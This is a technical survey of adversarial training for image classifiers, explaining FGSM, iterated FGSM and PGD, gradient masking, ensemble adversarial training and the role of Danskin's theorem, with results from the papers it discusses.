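# Adversarial training with the iterated fast gradient sign method

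## Adversarial examples and the gradient-sign attack

Adversarial training teaches a neural network, usually an image classifier, to resist small, deliberate changes to its input. At each training step, an algorithm alters the images to make the network fail, and the network then trains on the altered images with their original labels. In most work since 2017, that algorithm has been projected gradient descent (PGD), a version of the older iterated fast gradient sign method (IFGSM) that begins from a random starting point. Both methods grew out of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and replace its single large step with several small ones.

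An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a probability for each class. A loss function L converts these probabilities into one number, which is low when the correct class has a high probability. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. Ordinary training computes how the loss changes with each of the network's weights (the gradient with respect to the weights) and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Gradient-based attacks instead hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, and adjust the pixels to raise the loss. Both use backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in a network.

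### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong, although a person would still give the original answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used a general-purpose optimisation algorithm to search for the smallest change that would make a network assign an image to a chosen wrong class. They found such a change for every sample they tried, on every network they studied, and in most cases the altered image was hard to distinguish by eye from the original.

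These changes are far more harmful than random noise. One network in that work was a small classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Changes with an average size of 0.058, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors. The harm depends on the direction of the change, and a random direction is almost never harmful. Some of the altered digits also fooled other networks. Those made for a slightly larger network caused an error rate of 20.3% on this one.

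The changes can also fool a classifier without reaching it as exact pixel values. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed altered images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the photographs to a classifier, which still misclassified a large fraction of them.

### The perturbation radius and three kinds of accuracy

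To train against such changes, or to measure resistance to them, one has to say which changes count. Write x for the clean image and δ for the perturbation, the list of changes to its values. The usual rule is that no single value may change by more than a fixed amount ε, the perturbation radius:

|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, or in short ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

A colour image has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), and the limit applies to each of them. The max norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest absolute change to any of these values in the image. Most images store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers usually give ε as a fraction of 255. For example, ε = 8/255 allows every value to move up or down by as much as 8.

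Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justified the limit by the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not respond to smaller differences. Later work allows larger changes. Kurakin and colleagues kept most of their experiments to ε of 16 or less, reasoning that people see such changes as slight noise, if they see them at all. The limit only roughly captures whether two images look the same to a person. For example, shifting a picture sideways by one pixel hardly changes how it looks, but can change individual pixel values by far more than 8.

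With ε fixed, there are three different accuracies to report.

- Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly.
- Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it still classifies correctly under a named attack.
- Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier, a program that checks the whole allowed range at once, proves that no allowed perturbation changes the answer.

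The true share of inputs on which the network withstands every allowed perturbation lies between certified and robust accuracy. Robust accuracy can only overstate this share, and by how much depends on the attack, so a robust accuracy means little unless the attack is named. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested one adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, at ε = 8/255. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, and its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps.

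### FGSM: one step along the sign of the gradient

The attacker wants the allowed δ with the highest loss L(θ, x + δ, y), where θ stands for the network's weights and y for the correct label. For a deep network this function is far too complicated to maximise directly. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it by its linear approximation around the clean image. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, with one entry gᵢ for each value in the image, then

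L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

The limit applies to each δᵢ separately, so one can choose the best value for each without regard to the others. If gᵢ is positive, raising that value raises the loss, and the best choice is the largest increase allowed, δᵢ = +ε. If gᵢ is negative, the best choice is δᵢ = −ε. In both cases δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ), which gives the attack in one line:

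x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

This is FGSM, and it takes one run of backpropagation. The sign comes from limiting each entry of δ separately, not from any property of neural networks. If the limit were on the Euclidean length of δ, the best change would follow the gradient itself, scaled to the permitted length. Chan (2020) shows the two versions side by side in lecture slides.

The derivation also explains how changes too small to see can have a large effect. Under the linear approximation, FGSM raises the loss by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). If the gradient's entries have average magnitude m, this equals εmn, which grows in proportion to the number of input values n, even though no value changes by more than ε. If each value instead changed by ε in a random direction, the positive and negative terms would mostly cancel. With gradient entries of equal magnitude, the loss would typically change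 by about εm√n, which is about 55 times smaller for a CIFAR-10 image with its 3,072 values.

For logistic regression, the simplest two-class model, FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation for a given ε. The loss depends on the input only through a weighted sum of the pixels and rises steadily as that sum moves towards the wrong class, so the perturbation that moves the sum furthest in that direction also increases the loss the most. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. FGSM with ε = 0.25, for pixel values between 0 and 1, raised the error rate to 99%.

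Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though nonlinear, are close enough to linear for the attack to work, partly because their designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. FGSM at the same ε caused a stronger MNIST network to misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On GoogLeNet, a large network for classifying ImageNet photographs, a change equal to the smallest step of an 8-bit image changed the predicted class of their demonstration image.

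However, the approximation gets worse with distance. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found that FGSM produced error rates of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet for every ε from 2 to 32 (out of 255). If the loss were linear, a sixteenfold increase in ε would raise the error rate much more. The gradient at the clean image describes the loss near that image, but FGSM uses it to choose a point at the maximum allowed distance.

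### IFGSM, the basic iterative method and PGD

The obvious remedy is to take a smaller step, compute the gradient again at the new point, and repeat. Kurakin and colleagues introduced this procedure in the same paper as the photograph experiment, under the name "basic iterative method":

x₀ = x, xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))).

Here α is the step size, which is smaller than ε. The function Clip keeps each value within ε of its value in the clean image and between 0 and 255. With ε = 8, a value that starts at 250 may end anywhere from 242 to 255. Kurakin and colleagues used α = 1 and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. At ε = 8 this gives 10 steps, slightly more than the 8 needed to reach the edge of the allowed range. They chose the number of steps by rule of thumb to limit computation.

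Iterating FGSM makes the attack much stronger when the attacker has full access to the network. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) attacked the ImageNet classifier Inception v3 with FGSM and with the iterated version, which they call I-FGSM. FGSM succeeded on 72.3% of images and I-FGSM on 100%. I-FGSM's examples were less effective than FGSM's against Inception v4, which had not been used to make them, with a success rate of 22.8% compared with 28.2%. Dong and colleagues attribute this to I-FGSM's greedy steps, which can lead it to a poor local maximum specific to one network. This matters less for adversarial training, because the training program always has the network's own gradients.

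The literature has several names for what is nearly the same algorithm.

| Name | Starting point | Step size | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | the clean image | ε | 1 |
| Basic iterative method, IFGSM, I-FGSM | the clean image | a small α, such as 1/255 or ε/T | several (T) |
| FGSM^k | left open | a small α | k |
| PGD-K | a random point within the allowed range | a small α | K |

Dong and colleagues give α = ε/T as an alternative to clipping. With this step size, T steps from the clean image can never leave the ε range, but a value reaches the edge only if all of its steps go the same way. Mądry and colleagues call the multi-step attack FGSM^k and describe it as essentially projected gradient descent (PGD) on the negative loss. Descending the negative loss is the same as climbing the loss, and projecting onto a per-pixel limit is just clipping. PGD usually follows the gradient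 itself, but Mądry and colleagues step along its sign because this makes the step size easier to choose.

For training, they also began each attack from a random point around the clean image, which is now what distinguishes PGD from IFGSM in ordinary use. The *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, which documents a widely known collection of attack code, describes their attack as the basic iterative method applied to randomly chosen starting points. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* includes the random start as an on-off option in its sample code and gives a practical reason for using it. If every attack begins exactly at the training images, the network can end up with a loss that is nearly flat at those points and steep a short distance away, so the gradient at the starting point gives no useful information.

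### A worked example

A case with one pixel shows what the step size and the starting point do. Suppose that changing the pixel by δ changes the loss by

4δ − 0.5δ², with |δ| ≤ 8.

The slope of this curve is 4 − δ. The loss rises until δ = 4, where the gain is 8, and falls after that.

The slope at δ = 0 is 4, so FGSM steps in the positive direction to δ = 8. The linear approximation predicts a gain of 4 × 8 = 32, but the actual gain is 32 − 32 = 0 because the step goes over the peak and down the other side.

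IFGSM with α = 2 moves from 0 to 2, where the gain is 6, and then to 4, where the gain is 8. The slope at 4 is zero, so the attack stays there, at the true maximum. FGSM could not have found this maximum because it moves every value with a nonzero gradient to the edge of the range, and the maximum lies inside the range.

If PGD starts from the random point δ = −5, steps of 2 take it to −3, −1, 1 and 3. The slope is still positive at 3, so the attack moves to 5, where the slope is negative and sends it back to 3. It then alternates between 3 and 5 indefinitely, with a gain of 7.5 at both. Because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient, it moves just as far when it is near the peak as when it is far away. A smaller step size brings the attack closer to the peak, but it takes longer to get there. With steps of 1, the attack would reach the peak at δ = 4 exactly from the same start, but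 only after nine steps. From a start at −5.5, it would end up alternating between 3.5 and 4.5, for a gain of 7.875.

The curve in this example has only one peak, but the loss of a real network, as a function of thousands of pixel values, has many. The peak an attack reaches can depend on where it starts.

### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for weights with a low average loss on clean images. Adversarial training looks for weights with a low average loss when every image has undergone the worst change allowed. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

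min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E stands for the average over images and their labels. The inner maximisation is the attack: for fixed weights, find the allowed perturbation with the highest loss. The outer minimisation is the training: adjust the weights to bring that highest loss down. The order is important. The maximum sits inside the minimum, so the attacker chooses δ after the weights are set and with full knowledge of them. If one could drive the inner maximum close to zero for an image, no allowed perturbation of that image would fool the network, whatever method an attacker used to look for one.

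In practice, nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network inside a training loop, although FGSM gives it exactly for logistic regression. For deep networks, FGSM, IFGSM and PGD each return one perturbation, and the loss at that perturbation cannot exceed the maximum, so any attack gives only a lower bound. In the one-pixel example, the maximum gain is 8, but PGD started from −5 finds a gain of 7.5 and FGSM finds 0, which would wrongly suggest that an attacker cannot exploit the pixel. When an attack fails, either no harmful perturbation exists or the search missed it. Ruling out the second possibility requires an upper bound on the loss over the whole allowed range, which certified training computes.

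## 2014 to 2016: training on one-step attacks, and a failed attempt with iterated ones

The first large experiments with adversarial training used a single gradient step to estimate the inner maximum. Szegedy and colleagues had already trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial images in 2013, but their optimisation algorithm was too slow for extensive experiments. FGSM needs only one gradient, so a program can make new adversarial images from the network's current weights at every training step.

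### First results on MNIST

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a weighted sum of two losses, one for the clean image and one for its FGSM version:

c · L(θ, x, y) + (1 − c) · L(θ, x_adv, y).

They set c = 0.5, which weights both images equally, and tried no other values because this first guess worked well enough. They again used ε = 0.25, with a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions.

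The training helped on clean digits as well as altered ones, lowering the error rate on clean test images from 0.94% to 0.84%. A wider network, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, overfitted without adversarial training and had an error rate of 1.14%. With adversarial training, its error rate averaged 0.782% over five runs.

Adversarial training reduced the error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. The adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of images made to fool the original network. When it misclassified an adversarial image, it still gave the wrong class an average probability of 81.4%.

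Training on random noise did not have this effect. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on images in which every pixel moved up or down by ε at random, and another on images with uniform noise between −ε and ε. The networks' error rates under FGSM were 86.2% and 90.4%, respectively. Because random changes mostly cancel out, noisy images are rarely hard to classify and the network learns little from them.

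All of these figures measure the network's robustness to FGSM, the attack that produced the training images. They do not measure its robustness to attacks that take several steps.

### Kurakin and colleagues on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs. They trained Inception v3 on 50 machines, each of which processed a batch of 32 images per training step. In each batch, the training program replaced 16 images with adversarial versions and left the other 16 clean. The loss was

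(sum of the 16 clean losses + 0.3 × sum of the 16 adversarial losses) / (16 + 0.3 × 16).

Adversarial images therefore made up half of each batch but carried only about 23% of the weight.

Kurakin and colleagues found that a network trained with one fixed ε became robust only to that ε, so they drew a new ε for each image. The values came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 8, truncated to the range 0 to 16, so about seven in ten were below 8.

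For the attack, they chose a variant of FGSM that aims at a particular wrong class:

x_adv = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y_LL)).

Here y_LL is the least likely class, the one the network gives the lowest probability on the clean image. The minus sign makes the step lower the loss for this class, so the network becomes more likely to choose it. Repeating the step with a smaller step size and clipping gives the iterated least-likely-class attack.

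The table shows top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network's most probable class is correct.

| Attack | Training | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, least likely class | standard | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| One-step, least likely class | adversarial | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterated, least likely class | standard | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
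| Iterated, least likely class | adversarial | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| IFGSM (basic iterative method) | standard | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| IFGSM (basic iterative method) | adversarial | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy under the one-step attack at ε = 16 from 29.5% to 73.9%. It lowered clean accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, to 77.6%. But when the attacker repeated the same kind of step, accuracy dropped to 1.5%, barely above the 0.7% of a network with no adversarial training. Under IFGSM, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the standard one at every ε.

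Kurakin and colleagues still saw some protection against attackers who cannot see the network's weights. Such attackers have to make their adversarial images on another network, and images made with iterated attacks often fail to fool the target. At ε = 16, about 14% of the iterated least-likely-class images that fooled one copy of Inception v3 also fooled a second copy, compared with about 57% of the FGSM images.

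### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues avoided ordinary FGSM because a network trained on it classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones. Its accuracy was 87.0% on FGSM images at ε = 16 and 76.6% on clean images, so the attack was clearly not finding the worst perturbation.

Kurakin and colleagues called this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, so its perturbation contains information about that label. For example, against a linear classifier with two classes, A and B, FGSM raises the loss by subtracting the same pattern of signs from every image of class A and adding it to every image of class B. A more flexible network trained on these images could learn to identify the class from this pattern instead of from the object in the photograph. In a deep network the pattern varies from image to image, but Kurakin and colleagues believed that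 one-step perturbations were still simple and predictable enough to recognise.

The least-likely-class attack avoids this problem because it takes its target from the network's own output. When this attack was used for both training and testing, accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and 72.0% on adversarial images at ε = 16.

Label leaking also vanishes with iterated attacks, even when they use the correct label. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterated perturbations are more varied and harder to predict, but did not test this explanation directly. FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by exactly +ε or −ε, whereas IFGSM can leave a value almost anywhere in the allowed range. Mądry and colleagues similarly attributed label leaking to the very restricted set of images that FGSM produces.

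The effect was easy to miss in earlier work. Kurakin and colleagues went back to the MNIST network from 2014 and found that it showed the effect too, but on at most 79 of the 10,000 test images, far fewer than the attack caused it to misclassify.

*Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) did not follow their advice to train on least-likely or random classes. It reports that FGSM does more damage than either alternative, both to normally trained networks and to networks trained on any of the three attacks, and so uses FGSM. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reports a related effect in its study of catastrophic overfitting, a sudden failure of one-step training. Most of the clean images that the network misclassified were classified correctly after the attack altered them.

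### Training on iterated examples

Kurakin and colleagues also trained on iterated adversarial images. They described the outcome in a few sentences and gave no figures. The training took a lot of computation, did not make the network robust, and significantly reduced its accuracy on clean images. They suspected that resisting so many different perturbations might require much larger networks.

Within a year, multi-step training succeeded on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the basic idea was sound. Later experiments suggest several possible reasons it failed on ImageNet.

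Kurakin and colleagues had some evidence for their suspicion about model capacity. They trained versions of Inception v3 on one-step attacks, varying the number of filters in each layer from half to twice the usual number. Wider networks were consistently more robust to one-step attacks, and usually to iterated ones. Mądry and colleagues later found that very small networks learned nothing useful when trained against PGD.

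Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, tested how network depth affects adversarial training on ImageNet at ε = 16. Going from 152 to 338 layers raised robust accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, while the same increase in depth under ordinary training raised clean accuracy by 0.5 points. Robust accuracy was still rising at 638 layers. More capacity therefore helps, but these gains are too small for a lack of capacity to explain a complete failure.

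Kurakin and colleagues tested the mix of clean and adversarial images, but only with one-step attacks. Replacing all 32 images in each batch with adversarial ones, instead of 16, raised accuracy at ε = 16 from 75.4% to 75.8% but lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points, so they kept the half-and-half mix.

With multi-step attacks, mixing clean images with adversarial ones in training makes a large difference. Xie and Yuille trained a 152-layer network with 30-step PGD and tested it against a 2,000-step attack aimed at a random wrong class. Training on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images gave a robust accuracy of 20.9%, and removing the clean images raised it to 39.2%. The gap was larger with a 5-step training attack, where mixed training gave almost no robustness and training on adversarial images alone gave 35.9%.

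Xie and Yuille traced the problem to batch normalisation, a component that rescales each internal feature of a network using its mean and variance over the batch. Clean and adversarial images produce different means and variances, and an average over both fits neither well. Xie and Yuille used a technique from *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019) that keeps separate statistics for each kind of image. Robust accuracy returned to 38.3% with the clean images still in training. Replacing batch normalisation with a method that normalises each image separately gave 39.0%. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) confirmed the difference in statistics by comparing two ImageNet networks, one trained only on clean images and the other only on adversarial images.

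Kurakin and colleagues recommended both batch normalisation and mixed batches for ImageNet, the combination that Xie and Yuille found harmful. Mixing is therefore the best-supported explanation for the failure, but it has not been shown to explain the result on Inception v3. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) reports training that network with mixed batches and PGD. Its accuracy against the strongest attack they tried was only 3.9%, compared with 1.5% for the earlier network trained on one-step attacks, so PGD's random starting point was not enough to fix the problem. Kannan and colleagues wrote that mixed batches worked better for them than adversarial images alone, but gave no figures.

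Researchers are still studying how much weight to give clean images. In *ExGrad* (2026), an algorithm sets how the gradients from clean and adversarial images are combined in each update. It repeatedly gave the clean gradient a negative weight, and subtracting a small amount of that gradient improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 100-class version of ImageNet.

Xie and Yuille found that mixed training with ordinary batch normalisation held up against long attacks at ε = 8. They suggested that smaller perturbations leave clean and adversarial images more alike, so one set of normalisation statistics works for both. Kurakin and colleagues' maximum ε of 16 may therefore have made the ImageNet task harder, although most of the values they drew at random were below 8. Xie and Yuille used a fixed ε, so their experiments do not show whether drawing it at random helped or hurt.

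The loss of clean accuracy probably did not come from a fault in the procedure. Xie and Yuille's network trained only on adversarial images had a clean accuracy of 62.3%, compared with 78.9% for ordinary training. Their other robust versions of the same network, including those with separate statistics, reached between 64% and 68%. Kurakin and colleagues compared multi-step training with a one-step method that lowered clean accuracy by less than one point but gave almost no protection against iterated attacks.

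### Gradient masking

In the ImageNet experiments, a network that classified images with large one-step perturbations almost as accurately as clean images still failed when the attacker took smaller steps within the same range. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explained this in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* by pointing out that a network can achieve a low loss on FGSM images in two ways.

One is to become robust, so that no allowed perturbation causes a high loss. The other is to change the shape of the loss around each image so that the gradient no longer points towards harmful perturbations. In symbols, the second outcome is

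L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≪ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y).

The loss has this shape in the previous section's one-pixel example, where FGSM steps over the peak. If it had this shape around every training image, the network would appear robust during one-step training but still be vulnerable. This is called gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues compared it to reward hacking, in which a system achieves a high score in a way its designer did not intend.

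They then measured the effect in the network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. On a standard Inception v3, the one-step least-likely-class attack reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterated attack found, but on the adversarially trained network it reached only 7%. One-step and multi-step attacks also chose less similar directions, with their average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) falling from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradient's average length rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the loss was still steep near the images but sloped in directions unhelpful to a one-step attack.

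Two further attacks exposed the hidden weaknesses. The first used images made on other networks. Images made on a standard Inception v4 caused an error rate of 36.3% in the adversarially trained network, compared with 26.6% for one-step images made on that network itself. An attacker without access to the weights therefore did better than one who used them for a single step, the opposite of what Kurakin and colleagues had expected.

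The second attack spends half of ε on a random step before it computes the gradient:

x′ = x + (ε/2) · s, x_adv = x′ + (ε/2) · sign(∇L at x′),

where s is a list of random plus and minus ones. This is the FGSM version. For the least-likely-class version, the second step instead lowers the loss for that class. The attack still needs only one gradient, but it computes that gradient away from the distorted region around the clean image. At ε = 16 (out of 256), the least-likely-class version raised the error rate of the adversarially trained network from 26.6% to 64.8%. Taking two gradient steps of ε/2 gave only 58.3%. For this network, a random first step was better than following the gradient.

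Adding the random step to training did not solve the problem. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues trained a network on the FGSM version of this attack until it correctly classified more than 90% of images attacked this way, but its accuracy under 20-step PGD was only 18.0%.

### Ensemble adversarial training

Gradient masking is possible because the network's weights affect both the classification and the attack. As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of the adversarial images from other networks whose weights stay fixed. Training cannot make those images weaker by distorting the gradient, so the network has to learn to classify them.

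In one version, Tramèr and colleagues trained Inception v3 using three fixed networks. For each batch, they chose one of the three or Inception v3 itself as the source, and replaced half of the images with one-step adversarial versions made using that source. They then tested the trained network on images made by running several attacks on three other networks. The table shows the error rates.

| Training of Inception v3 | Clean images | One-step attack on the network itself | Strongest transferred attack |
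|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| One-step adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Ensemble adversarial, three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

The ensemble method made transferred attacks less effective and reduced gradient masking. One gradient step now produced 18% of the loss that an iterated attack produced, almost the same share as on a standard network. The error rate under a direct one-step attack rose, partly because only a quarter of the adversarial batches were made with the network's own gradients. A larger network trained in the same way finished first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition on defences against transferred attacks.

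The method did not protect against an attacker with full access. Tramèr and colleagues found that iterated attacks caused about as many errors as on the one-step network, and Kannan and colleagues measured an accuracy of 1.3%. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) instead adds penalty terms to the training loss to counter gradient masking, and reports robustness to multi-step attacks as well.

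Even against transferred attacks, the protection depended on which network the attacker used. Tramèr and colleagues proved that their method limits the error from future transferred attacks, provided those attacks are not much stronger on average than the ones in training. Kannan and colleagues made a stronger transferred attack by creating adversarial images on a network trained on multi-step attacks. These images reduced the accuracy of an ensemble-trained Inception v3 under transferred attacks from 66.6% to 47.1%.

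## 2017: multi-step training succeeds

Unlike ensemble adversarial training, the method of Mądry and colleagues generates all its adversarial images by attacking the network being trained. It uses PGD for these attacks and trains only on the resulting images. Under multi-step attacks, their networks still correctly classified about nine in ten MNIST images and almost half of CIFAR-10 images. Most later work on adversarial training builds on their procedure.

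### The training loop

Once ε, α and K are set, training repeats the following steps.

1. Draw a batch of clean images with their labels.
2. Give each image a random starting perturbation, with every entry drawn uniformly between −ε and ε.
3. With the weights fixed, take one step of size α along the sign of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels.
4. Clip the result, as in IFGSM.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the attack has taken K steps.
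6. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the final perturbed images and the original labels, and update the weights.

On CIFAR-10, with pixels from 0 to 255, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8, α = 2 and K = 7. On MNIST, with pixels from 0 to 1, they used ε = 0.3, α = 0.01 and K = 40. One weight update on CIFAR-10 therefore takes eight runs of backpropagation instead of one.

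Besides making it harder to mask gradients at the clean images, the random start gives the network a different adversarial image each time it trains on the same photograph. Researchers testing a finished network often run PGD from several starting points and keep the worst result. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in doing this during training. Each pass through the training set already uses new starting points, so the restarts are spread over the whole of training.

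The step size has to be large enough for the attack to move around the allowed range. A pixel value that starts at the clean image is ε from either edge, but after a random start it may be almost 2ε from the edge where the loss is highest. With ε = 8, seven steps of 2 add up to 14, so a value that starts at −8 can get no further than +6. On MNIST, the 40 steps add up to 0.4, and crossing the range takes 0.6. The training attack therefore cannot reach every point from every start. For one set of later tests, Mądry and colleagues used 100 steps of 2.5ε/100, which add up to more than the 2ε needed to cross the range.

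The batch no longer contains clean images, because the min-max objective includes only the worst-case loss. Minimizing that loss still pushes the network toward classifying clean images correctly. Zero is an allowed perturbation, so the worst-case loss is never lower than the clean loss.

The attack's final point is not always the best one it reached. In the one-pixel example from the first section, a run with steps of 2 that starts at −5.5 eventually alternates between 2.5 and 4.5, where the gains are 6.875 and 7.875. Which point comes last depends on whether K is even or odd. *Training and evaluating networks via command line*, a documentation page for the "robustness" code library, lists a setting for training on either the best point of the run or the final one. By default, the library takes 7 steps and uses the best point.

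### Danskin's theorem and the weight update

Step 6 treats the final perturbation as a constant, even though it depends on the weights. To see why this might be allowed, let φ(θ) be the worst-case loss for one image, the inner maximum in the training objective.

Changing the weights affects φ in two ways. It changes the loss at the current worst perturbation, and it also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from the 1960s, allows one to ignore the second effect when computing the gradient. If the loss is smooth enough and exactly one perturbation δ* has the highest loss, then

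∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y), with δ* held fixed.

For example, suppose a network has one weight w and one pixel, and its loss is 2wδ − δ², where the perturbation δ has a wide allowed range. The worst perturbation is δ* = w, so the worst-case loss is φ(w) = w². At w = 3, the worst perturbation is 3 and the loss is 9. If w rises to 3.1, the loss is 9.6 if the perturbation stays at 3, and 9.61 if the attacker adjusts it to 3.1. The adjustment adds only 0.01 because the loss is near its peak in δ, where small changes in δ barely affect it. As the change in w gets smaller, the adjustment's share of the increase shrinks to zero.

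This result justifies the training loop. To lower the worst-case loss, one can find the worst perturbation, hold it fixed and take an ordinary training step on the perturbed image, without differentiating through the K steps of the attack.

### Where the theorem's conditions fail

The theorem requires a loss whose gradient changes continuously with the weights. Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones, so their gradient jumps at zero. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several values, causes similar jumps. Mądry and colleagues argued that this does not matter in practice because training almost never lands exactly on a jump. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) extends the theorem to such losses but still needs at least one optimal perturbation. If the attack returns a suboptimal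 one, the gradient there can be zero, which would stop training even though the worst-case loss could still fall.

PGD may stop at a local maximum that is not the highest point in the allowed range. Mądry and colleagues answered that the theorem can be applied to a smaller region in which that local maximum is the highest point. The theorem then shows that the update lowers the loss at that adversarial example, but it gives no guarantee for the rest of the allowed range. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also notes that the theorem does not strictly apply, and relies on the training working well in practice.

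A further problem arises when several perturbations tie for the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues claimed, as a corollary of the theorem, that a step against the gradient at any one of them would still lower the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is false. *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, a set of lecture slides by their co-author Cevher, gives a simple counterexample. Suppose the loss is wδ, where the perturbation δ is between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is |w|. At w = 0, every perturbation gives a loss of zero, so they all tie. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient with respect to w is 1, and the update makes w negative. This lowers the loss at δ = 1 but raises it at δ = −1, so the worst-case loss rises from its minimum of zero.

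The original proof shows that a step along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, and concludes that the opposite step must lower it. This is true where the worst-case loss is smooth, but at a sharp corner such as the one in |w|, steps in both directions can raise it. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes how, as a result, a training update that makes a network less sensitive to one adversarial version of an image can make it more sensitive to others.

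Exact ties may be rare, but near ties cause similar trouble when updates have a realistic size. At w = 0.01, the only worst perturbation is δ = 1, and its gradient gives the right direction. But a step of 0.1 overshoots to w = −0.09, raising |w| from 0.01 to 0.09.

Latorre and colleagues proposed an alternative, Danskin's Descent Direction, which uses several adversarial versions of each image to find an update that lowers the worst-case loss. On CIFAR-10, they found that it raised robustness faster than PGD training early on in networks with smooth units and no batch normalisation. PGD training gave better results in networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, which are far more common. The researchers wrote that current theory cannot explain why.

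The case for the training loop is therefore mainly experimental. Mądry and colleagues observed that the loss on PGD examples fell steadily during training, and took this as a sign that they were solving the min-max problem. This is weak evidence on its own, because gradient masking also lowers the training loss. In the same experiments, they trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples until its average loss on them was 0.00557, but it misclassified every test image under PGD.

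### How much the starting point matters

To find out how close PGD comes to the worst perturbation, Mądry and colleagues attacked five test images from each dataset, using 100,000 random starting points per image. They ran each attack until the loss stopped rising, and tested both normally and adversarially trained networks.

For a given image and network, the final losses fell within a narrow range. The loss rose at similar rates across the plotted runs and levelled off after a few steps. The final losses were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

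The runs ended at different peaks. Their end points were about as far apart as two random points in the allowed range would be on average, which is about 41% of the distance between opposite corners. The perturbations were almost perpendicular to each other. On a straight line between two peaks, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Some of the perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the clean image. FGSM cannot produce these, because its step always points partly along that gradient.

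These findings help explain why one start per batch is enough. If most peaks have a similar loss, it matters little which one the attack reaches. But they also make the problem with Danskin's theorem more serious, because when an image has many distant peaks with nearly equal loss, one adversarial example may not represent the others.

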